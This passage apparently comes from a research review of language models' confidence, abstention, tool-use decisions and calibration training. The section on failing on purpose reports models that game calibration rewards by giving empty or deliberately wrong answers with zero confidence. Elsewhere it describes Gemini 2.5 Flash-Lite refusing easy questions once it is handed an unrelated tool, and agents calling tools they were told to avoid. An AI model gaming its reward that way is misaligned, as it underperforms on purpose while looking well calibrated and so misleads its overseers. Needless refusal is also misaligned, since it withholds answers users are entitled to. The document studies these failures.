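| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right, but it predicted quite well whether the model would send the answer. Results for token probabilities were mixed, and across all the tests of these four models they predicted both outcomes about equally well. Across eight models, four tests and several prompts, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The difference also appeared in models that reason before answering, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

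Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of *commit-readiness*, meaning how ready the model is to commit to its answer. But a difference between the two AUROCs doesn't establish this by itself. A model whose confidence always equaled its probability of being right, and which answered whenever that probability was at least 80%, would show the same difference, because even exact probabilities can't perfectly predict which answers are right.

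Kumaran tries to solve this problem by subtracting from each stated confidence the part that token probability can predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it didn't predict correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

This argument has a gap. In the account Kumaran wants to rule out, the model decides by comparing the noisy estimate with a threshold, so the noise affects the decision too. If a model wrongly believes it is 90% likely to be right that Memphis Depay scored the goal, that mistake leads it both to state high confidence and to send the answer. The mistake therefore helps predict whether the model answers, but not whether Depay scored. The result fits "readiness to commit" and "an inaccurate estimate of being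 right, which the model acts on" equally well.

In a few cases, the remainder was even lower for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran treats this reversal as further evidence, but it could be a by-product of the subtraction. If two answers both have the label "Almost certain", the one with the higher token probability gets the lower remainder and is also more likely to be right.

### One state behind the rating and the decision

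Kumaran's experiments on activations are more convincing, at least on whether confidence affects decisions. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold the answer, but with an AUROC of 0.66 whether the answer was right. Probes on activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, scored 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the later decision therefore appears after the model has answered.

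The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that the model will compute the decision itself from nearly the same text, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. Still, the timing shows that the model's inclination to stand by its answer exists before anyone asks about it.

Kumaran also found a steering pattern by comparing answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing Gemma 4's activations along this pattern towards low confidence made it abstain more. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of the questions before steering. This experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment because the pattern came from ratings the model gave when it had no option to abstain.

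There is good evidence that an internal state affects both the confidence a model states and whether it gives its answer. Asking a model how sure it is is therefore not an independent check on its decision to answer. If that internal state is wrong, the stated confidence and the decision will usually both be wrong.

### How can all three results be true?

A model's confidence can determine which answers it would withhold first, but how many it withholds also depends on its threshold for answering. Suppose its confidence in three answers is 95%, 70% and 40%. It gives only the first answer if the threshold is 80% and all three if the threshold is 30%, though the confidence ranking is the same in both cases. The two studies with Kumaran as first author mainly tested this ranking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the threshold moves when the stakes change and found that it hardly does.

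The wording of the prompt does affect the threshold. When Kumaran removed the warning to be careful from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstentions fell from 72% to 35%. With the original threshold instructions, Gemma 3 abstained on only about a third of the questions at thresholds above 80%, but with the chosen paraphrase it abstained on all of them at a threshold of 100%. Models seem to react to phrases that call for caution, and GPT-4o also reacts to an explicit percentage, but when given a penalty for wrong answers, they must calculate the threshold themselves. Researchers could test whether this calculation is the obstacle by giving one model the same questions twice, once with a penalty of 10 and once with the equivalent threshold of 91%.

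The penalty experiment judged models by their stated confidence. For models that don't reason first, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. A model that is 94% confident should keep answering until λ reaches about 15, so Qwen3-Next-Think's willingness to answer was often consistent with its stated confidence, even though that confidence was mistaken. GPT-5-nano's answers at higher penalties were not consistent with its confidence, which averaged 51% and justified answering only when λ was about 1 or less.

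Hard questions make both problems worse. On the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, models were right more than half the time, so a fairly low confidence threshold for answering did limited harm. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, but no model abstained on more than 46% of questions in any test, even though they were prompted to be cautious.

Reasoning also makes token probabilities less useful, because by the end of a long chain of reasoning a model has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 100%. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Stated confidence may therefore be the most practical measure for models that reason first, and it is also the measure most closely tied to their readiness to answer.

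Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all three studies. The Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience* suggest that some newer models abstain much more readily. But that test uses the same instruction and penalty for every model, so it can't show whether the Gemini 4 models would answer more often when the penalty for mistakes is low.

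## Do models use tools when they need them?

A model either calls a tool or answers without one, so researchers can observe its decision directly. They can compare that decision with what the model can do unaided, without first interpreting a measure of its confidence.

Early tests found that models called tools far too often. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) defined the rate of tool overuse as the share of all questions that a model gets right without tools but calls a tool for anyway. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rate can't exceed the share of questions that the model gets right without tools, so a weak model will have a low rate however many calls it makes.

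XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on GPT models, were given 50 GSM8K questions that needed no tools. They were told to use tools only when necessary, but XAgent used its file system 35 times and AgentGPT ran code 16 times. Both took about ten times as long as GPT alone. In one case, AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already given the answer.

Qian and colleagues blamed poor decisions about tool use on models' inability to recognise when their own knowledge is sufficient. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues argued that models mostly do recognise this but go wrong afterwards.

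### Needless calls and missing calls

Cheng and colleagues count a model as needing a tool for any question that it gets wrong at least once in ten runs. They used this rule to label their arithmetic problems and the TruthfulQA questions for each of four small open models. They then gave the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search engine for TruthfulQA, and recorded which questions led to a tool call.

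All figures in the table are shares of the questions in that set. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows what the mismatch would have been if the model had never called a tool.

| | Needless calls | Missing calls | Total mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
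| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

Qwen3-8B heavily overused the calculator but underused the search engine. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, though to a lesser extent. So a developer can't fix either model by making it more or less willing to call tools overall.

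In seven of the eight cases, the model would have matched its own needs better by never calling a tool. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 31% of the problems where it didn't need it and only 25% of those where it did. The comparison with never calling a tool treats missed and needless calls as equally bad, which they usually aren't. For example, a missed calculator call can mean a wrong answer, while a needless one takes a little extra time. Still, the comparison shows that the models' decisions depended little on what they could do without tools.

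### Two probes

Cheng and colleagues split the decision into recognising that a tool is needed and then calling one, to find out which stage goes wrong. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. They trained both probes at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the query.

The probes' scores are *Matthews correlation coefficients* (MCC), which are 1 if every prediction is right and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the truth. The call probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere. The need probe also scored above 0.4 across many layers on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The same difference appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, where the need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA.

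Each probe assigns a weight to each activation, and the weights define a direction in activation space. If a model called tools because it registered a need for them, we might expect the two probes' directions to be similar. They sometimes were in the middle layers, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. But they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model selects its next token. In the 70B model's final layer, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle) was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on TruthfulQA.

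Cheng and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the mismatch, but it may do little more than restate it. For the four small models, the MCC between needing a tool and calling one was −0.07 to 0.23. Two probes trained on almost unrelated labels will tend to point in different directions.

A right angle between the probes' directions doesn't prove that the two signals are independent, either. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. The directions are at right angles, but the probes always give the same result.

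### Where do the errors arise?

Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by following individual questions through both stages for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the need probe's output at the last token and final layer as the model's belief about whether it needed a tool. In most mismatches, the probe was right about whether the model needed a tool, but the model did the opposite. The probe's output was close to 0 or 1 in many of these cases, so they weren't all borderline questions. Cheng and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*.

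The researchers then used the probe to control tool calls. When it predicted that the model needed a tool, they forced the model to produce the token that opens a tool call. Otherwise, they blocked that token. They tested this on questions they hadn't used to train the probe. The middle column below again shows what would happen without any tool calls, using the figures for the full sets.

| | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, no calls | Mismatch, probe decides |
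|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-8B | 41.58% | about 14% | 9.42% |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1-8B | 37.83% | about 41% | 14.75% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-8B | 30.49% | about 26% | 19.92% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.1-8B | 28.66% | about 28% | 15.85% |

Qwen3-8B has the largest drop, from 41.58% to 9.42%, but simply removing its calculator would have achieved most of it. The results for Llama are better evidence that the probe can identify which questions need a tool, because neither "always call" nor "never call" comes close to 14.75%.

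These figures also provide a check on the knowing-doing gap. When the probe decides, every remaining mismatch is a mistake by the probe. If both experiments used the same probe, it was right for at least 41.58 − 9.42 = 32.16 percentage points of Qwen3-8B's original mismatch on arithmetic, or 77% of the model's errors. The minimum for Llama on arithmetic is 61%, but on TruthfulQA it is only 35% for Qwen and 45% for Llama.

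On arithmetic, most errors arose after the activations already contained the right verdict. The same may be true on TruthfulQA, but the test on new questions doesn't establish it. The question-by-question trace seems to have included questions the probe was trained on, which would make recognition look better than it is.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which either introduces a direct answer or states that a tool is needed. The model then writes the rest. For Qwen3-4B, this cut the average number of calls per task from 0.94 to 0.58, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. Prompts were much less selective. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed their behaviour, and telling them that tools were expensive also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them.

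### Does the model know what the probe reads?

A working repair shows that the activations contain useful information about whether the model needs a tool, but it doesn't show that the model knows it needs one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses.

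The information may also be about the question rather than the model. For example, 867 × 671 is clearly harder than 21 + 59, and a probe can learn to detect the length of an expression or the size of its numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why the need for a tool is easier to detect in arithmetic than in factual questions. They report no comparison with a classifier given only the text.

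*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows why such a comparison matters. It examines whether agents ask the user a question or act straight away. Probes predicted the agents' choice almost perfectly (AUROC about 1.0), but on the Qwen models, a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and a few facts about the task reached 0.93 to 0.99.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* partly controls for general task difficulty with a second probe, trained only to tell tasks designed to be easy from tasks designed to be hard. At similar numbers of calls, Qwen3-4B was 82.2% accurate with this probe and 84.8% with the one trained on its own successes and failures. The model-specific labels helped, but a general sense of difficulty accounted for much of the result. The paper acknowledges that its probe may depend on surface cues.

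A probe also has an unfair advantage over the model because it learns from hundreds of labelled examples what counts as needing a tool, including that nine right answers out of ten isn't good enough. The model hasn't been told this. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) makes the same point about probes that detect whether statements are true. Once the researchers had also fine-tuned the model for the task, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of three sets of questions.

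Philosophers have asked what else such a signal needs to count as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to some degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The need signal is fairly accurate, at least on arithmetic. But the "use" requirement complicates the idea of a knowing-doing gap, because the more convincingly an experiment shows that a signal doesn't influence what the model does, the less reason there is to call it the model's belief.

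Cheng and colleagues tested for influence only in the second stage. Pushing the activations along the call probe's direction reversed 66% to 100% of the mismatched decisions. They didn't push along the need probe's direction, arguing that no output directly shows what a model recognises, and they describe that probe's results as correlational. Counting tool calls after such a push would still be informative, because a change would at least show that the model can act on the signal.

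TruthfulQA poses a separate problem because its questions test whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model may answer such a question wrongly in all ten runs because it has learned a falsehood, for instance that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It already has an answer, so nothing would prompt it to search. The ten-run rule gives this question the same label as one about an obscure fact the model never learned. A probe could then do well by detecting that a question looks designed to elicit a misconception, and a "missing call" may just be a confident mistake.

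### Asking the model

The diagnosis changes if we ask the models whether they need a tool. By this measure, they are worse at recognizing the need than at acting on it. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues had the four small models say "yes" or "no" to this question before answering. The replies matched actual need poorly, with an MCC of at most 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every question in TruthfulQA. But the models mostly did what they had said. On arithmetic, their calls contradicted their replies on 2% to 20% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B never searched on TruthfulQA.

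The researchers object that a model tends to stay consistent with a reply already in its context. In 18% to 49% of cases, asking the question also changed whether the model called a tool, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how models behave when nobody asks.

Li and colleagues avoid the first problem by keeping the two measurements separate. Their set of 1,076 tasks, KAware, includes 310 that require tools, 398 "internal" ones that don't, and 368 that combine the two. In their method, KAPRO, they give each model every task twice. In one prompt, they list the available tools and ask which are essential. In the other, they just present the task with the tools available and record which ones the model calls.

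They compare the tools a model names or calls with those on the answer key. The score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If a task requires only a weather service and the model calls that and an encyclopedia, it scores 1/2. For internal tasks the key is empty, so a model scores 1 if it names or calls nothing and 0 otherwise. The joint score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

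The table shows the results on internal tasks for six of the 18 models.

| | Named no tool | Called no tool | Joint score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.22% | 58.54% | 72.22 | 60.80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.09% | 32.66% | 44.15 | 86.68% |
| GPT-4o | 24.37% | 46.48% | 31.98 | 59.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 44.72% | 14.45% | 21.84 | 96.23% |
| Qwen3-max | 13.32% | 18.59% | 15.52 | 95.98% |
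| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 8.04% | 45.48% | 13.66 | 90.45% |

GPT-5's results fit the idea of a knowing-doing gap well. On the internal tasks, it almost always judged that no tool was essential, but it called one 41% of the time. The gap was wider on the mixed tasks, where it named exactly the right tools 82% of the time but called exactly those tools only 9% of the time. Qwen3-max, by contrast, usually both named and called tools on the internal tasks.

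Most models were more like Qwen3-max. For 15 of the 18, the most common error on internal tasks was getting both the naming and the calling wrong. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and o4-mini, more often got the naming right but called a tool anyway. So whether models fail at knowing or at doing depends partly on whether "knowing" is defined as what a probe can extract or as what the model replies when asked.

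On the tasks that require tools, all 18 models scored above 96 for naming them, but nearly every tool on offer seems to have been needed. A model that called every tool essential would therefore get almost full marks on these tasks and zero on the internal tasks. Qwen3-235B came close to that pattern, with 98.71 on the tasks that require tools and 8.04 on the internal ones.

Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's score for calling the tools it needed from 57 to 97. But the share of internal tasks on which it called no tools fell from 45% to 19%, so some of the improvement came from calling tools more often in general.

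### What identical labels do to the results

KAware's labels are the same for every model. KAware classified a tool as external if it met any of six criteria, such as needing live or private data, changing something in the outside world or performing complex computations. When three people relabelled 400 tools, they agreed with the automatic labels about 90% of the time. This is evidence that the labels follow the criteria, but it doesn't show what each model can do without tools.

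The pass rates can't provide this information, because the models had tools available during the tests. Qwen3-max called tools on 81% of the internal tasks and GPT-5 on 41%, so the extra calls may partly explain why Qwen3-max passed more often.

It is also unclear why GPT-5 failed almost four in ten tasks that are supposedly within any model's abilities. Six other models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, passed between 58% and 61% of them. Such different models are unlikely to have the same knowledge boundary, so the cause may be the tasks or the grading. Either way, we can't assume GPT-5 was right to use tools sparingly.

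KAware applies the same labels to every model, which weakens its ranking of models by self-awareness. It penalises a weaker model for calling a tool it needs on a task labelled "internal", and a stronger model for managing a computation labelled "external" without one. Li and colleagues recognise that the boundary between the two will move as models improve, and they plan to update the labels.

Disagreement between a model's two responses doesn't depend on the labels. On 42% of the internal tasks, GPT-5 either judged that no tool was essential and then called one, or did the reverse. This isn't always a contradiction, because the model was first asked which tools are *essential*, and it might reasonably use one that is only helpful.

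### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

Calling a tool doesn't always help, even when a model needs it. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B arithmetic word problems with large numbers. The model called the calculator on 97% of them and got 2% right. When the researchers kept only its first calls, on at most a fifth of the problems, it got 14% right. Fewer calls helped because the model often failed to use the calculator's results properly. Llama-3.2-3B also had the most missing calls in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who didn't check whether those calls would have produced right answers.

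Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, describe the entities from chat logs. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for factual accuracy without a search engine and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for about a third of the entities and again scored 0.85. Picking the better of the two results for each entity would have given 0.94. Some of that improvement depends on luck that no model could foresee, but GPT-5.5 achieved almost none of it by choosing when to search. It sometimes searched after stating that it needed no help, and it both overestimated and underestimated its needs.

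Probes predicted fairly well whether a model needed help, usually better than the model's own statements did. They were much less reliable at predicting whether a search would help.

Counting tool calls doesn't show whether an irrelevant tool makes models worse at questions they could otherwise answer. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and paired each with a tool from the same subject area that couldn't answer it, such as a service for looking up data on places. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but 63.5% with the irrelevant tool available.

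Needless calls explain only part of this. Zeng and colleagues report that leading models call a tool about 20% of the time when none of the available tools is relevant. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4% even though it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. For example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool twice as often and got every question right.

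Adding the tool didn't change what Flash-Lite knew, but it made the model decline questions well inside its knowledge boundary. The model seems to treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what it may talk about. Flash-Lite would still score very well on a test that checks only whether a model avoids unnecessary tool calls. Paturi and colleagues found that adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, but across the models it also eliminated some necessary tool calls.

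## Can training align what a model does with what it knows?

A prompt or a probe can correct a model's decisions from outside, but only training can change the decisions the model makes by itself. Ordinary training tends to widen the gap between the knowledge and decision boundaries, because it rewards right answers without checking whether the model had good grounds for them. Researchers have tried several other rewards, and most made the confidence that models report more accurate, but fewer changed what the models do.

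### Why a pretrained model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem back to pretraining. They compare generating a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In this task, half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do the task by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

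error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards 0, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

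A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to 0. If the training text contains no clue to the birthday, the model can only guess whether a date is right, so its classification error is about 1/2. The formula then implies that nearly every date it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

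This result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, though its δ would be large. (A small δ means only that the statements the model accepts get about the right total probability. Even a model with no information that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of 0.) Post-training could therefore teach a model to decline to answer.

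### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training hasn't solved the problem because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 0 and guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 0. Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The model that declines the other 40 scores 60, and the one that guesses scores about 64. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but a response with errors could still score higher.

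*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score responses during post-training. It warns that if these programs give higher scores to long, confident text, training will favour detailed fabrications.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in each question of mainstream tests. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the threshold rule described earlier, with λ written as t/(1 − t). (The paper pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) With an explicit target, developers don't have to guess how cautious the testers want the model to be, and one model can be the best at every target.

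The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how closely developers train for those scores. The Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates suggest that developers can choose a different balance. Stating a penalty also does little if a model can't act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that ten models hardly abstained more when the penalty rose, though Kalai and colleagues could answer that nobody had rewarded those models for learning to do so.

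### When only success counts, searching is free

Agent training has a similar flaw. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent maximizes it by searching whenever a search makes a right answer even slightly more likely. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that an agent answered correctly with zero, one or two searches early in training. By the end, the agent searched more on all three groups, and it got some of the questions wrong after reading misleading results.

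Part of that increase may be regression to the mean. The trained agent averages about three searches on such questions, so the cases the researchers picked had unusually few, and the number would probably have risen towards the average anyway. In their main results, the trained agent searches slightly less than the same model without this training (3.16 versus 3.43 times per question). The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls that Zeng and colleagues measured is better evidence that rewarding only success encourages tool use.

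### Teaching a model to refuse

An early remedy was to fine-tune models on examples of refusal. R-Tuning, a method published in 2024, estimates which training questions a model can answer, then teaches it to answer those and decline the rest. Park and colleagues applied it to a pretrained version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model's average precision, the measure used in the R-Tuning paper, rose from 15% to 93%. But its d'type2 fell from 0.44 to −0.24, and its trivia accuracy from 43% to 21%.

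The other figures suggest that the model had learned to say it didn't know the answer almost every time. Its replies about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 78.5% of the questions, slightly below the 78.8% it would have scored by replying "No" to every question. The negative d'type2 doesn't mean much with so few "Yes" replies, but the model clearly hadn't learned to recognise which questions it could answer.

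### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of teaching refusal, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward accurate confidence. Their model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence therefore earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the model reports its real chance of being right.

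They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other sets as well.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
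| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the middle row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on both halves of the table. That is what we would see if the model stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell during training only because it got more questions right. (This model had no training in stating a confidence, so the researchers had to add a sentence to its output to obtain one.)

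The Brier term made the stated confidence much better calibrated and barely reduced accuracy. The reward seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. Asking the model in the middle row to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

For two thirds of the training questions, Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model could therefore have learned to detect missing text, which has little to do with knowing what it remembers. But the improvement carried over to TriviaQA, where the model had no text to consult. Its AUROC there was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the model rewarded only for right answers. Its calibration error was still 0.34 on the more obscure facts of SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time.

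### Why a model might fail on purpose

Under a proper scoring rule, a model scores best on average for a given answer by reporting its actual confidence, but it can also change the answer. If the reward depends only on how well the model assesses itself, the model can earn it most reliably by giving a wrong answer and reporting that it is wrong.

Park and colleagues use a similar reward, which depends on whether the model replies "Yes" or "No" when asked if it knows the answer. It gets 1 point if it answers correctly and 1 point if its reply matches its result:

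| | Replies "Yes" | Replies "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. The next table compares its expected reward for trying and reporting honestly with its reward for deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.24 | 0 |
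| Right answer plus Brier term | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right answer plus log loss term | −0.07 | 0 |
| Match between reply and result only | 0.60 | 1 |
| Right answer plus match | 1.20 | 1 |

The combined Brier reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. With log loss, which has no upper limit, a model whose chance of success is below about 65% gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence than by making an honest attempt.

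Models do learn to exploit these rewards. Damani and colleagues took a model that was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and trained it further with the Brier term alone. It began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to 0 while its calibration was perfect. Applying the reward only to the parts of the output after the answer prevented this, but the AUROC was then just 0.53. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the log loss version almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The log loss reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, so models don't always learn to exploit a reward that can be exploited.

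Park and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they rewarded only the match between reply and result. Qwen2.5 1.5B started answering "I don't know" to every trivia question. Smaller training steps prevented a complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%.

The combined reward removes the advantage of failing on purpose, but it doesn't always reward trying. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, a "Yes" earns 2p points on average and a "No" always earns 1, so the model should reply "Yes" when p is above 50%. Below that, it earns 1 point for a "No" whether or not it tries to answer, so the reward doesn't encourage it to retain facts that it only sometimes recalls.

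### Many thresholds in one reward

Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance first tried to train a model directly on Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets. For each mathematics problem, they picked a random target t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. But Qwen3-4B declined to answer about equally often whatever the target was, and it declined too often even at a target of 0, where it should always have guessed.

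The researchers attribute this to noisy training. The penalties were extreme, since a wrong answer loses 99 points when t is 0.99, and the average penalty over all targets between 0 and 1 is infinite. The experiment was also preliminary and used only one small model, so it is weak evidence that models can't learn to follow a stated target.

Their next method asks the model for a confidence, q, and lets a program decide. The program gives the model's answer if q is at least t and abstains otherwise. To avoid enormous penalties, they rescale the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision at each target unchanged. Averaging over all targets gives a reward of

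2qc − q²,

which equals c − (q − c)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. That reward therefore has a practical meaning. It measures how well a user would do on average by relying on the model's confidence, if every threshold were equally likely.

The table shows results after training on mathematics problems. The "critic" is a second network that some training methods use to predict how much reward the model will earn. Here, its prediction at the end of each answer serves as the confidence.

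| | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Reward for stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |

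After training, the small model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on BeyondAIME much better than GPT-5's did (GPT-5's AUROC was 0.71). When the small model answered only if its confidence was above a threshold, its ratio of right to wrong answers was about 2.2 times as high as when it answered every question, averaged over all thresholds. For GPT-5, the ratio was about 1.2 times as high.

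The SimpleQA results only partly support Wu, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones transferred to some extent, but its level of confidence didn't. Its accuracy was 6% and its calibration error was 0.46, which means its average confidence was about 52%. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.05 it would have got by stating 6% confidence every time. A user who accepted only answers with at least 50% confidence would still have received many wrong ones.

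The researchers also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although they only knew whether the final answer was right. When they multiplied the steps' confidences to get an overall figure, the model could stay overconfident about each step, because ten steps at 80% each give a suitably low 11% for a wrong solution. Using the lowest confidence instead forced the model to give at least one step of a wrong solution a low confidence. This method raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, while multiplication raised it to 0.74.

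### Breeding models that know what they know

Park and colleagues trained models on their combined reward with an *evolution strategy*. In each round, they made many copies of a model and added small random changes to each copy's parameters. They asked every copy trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. They then moved the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that earned the most reward. This method suits a reward that depends on two conversations, because standard gradient-based training can't easily trace such a reward back through both.

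| | d'type2 before | d'type2 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

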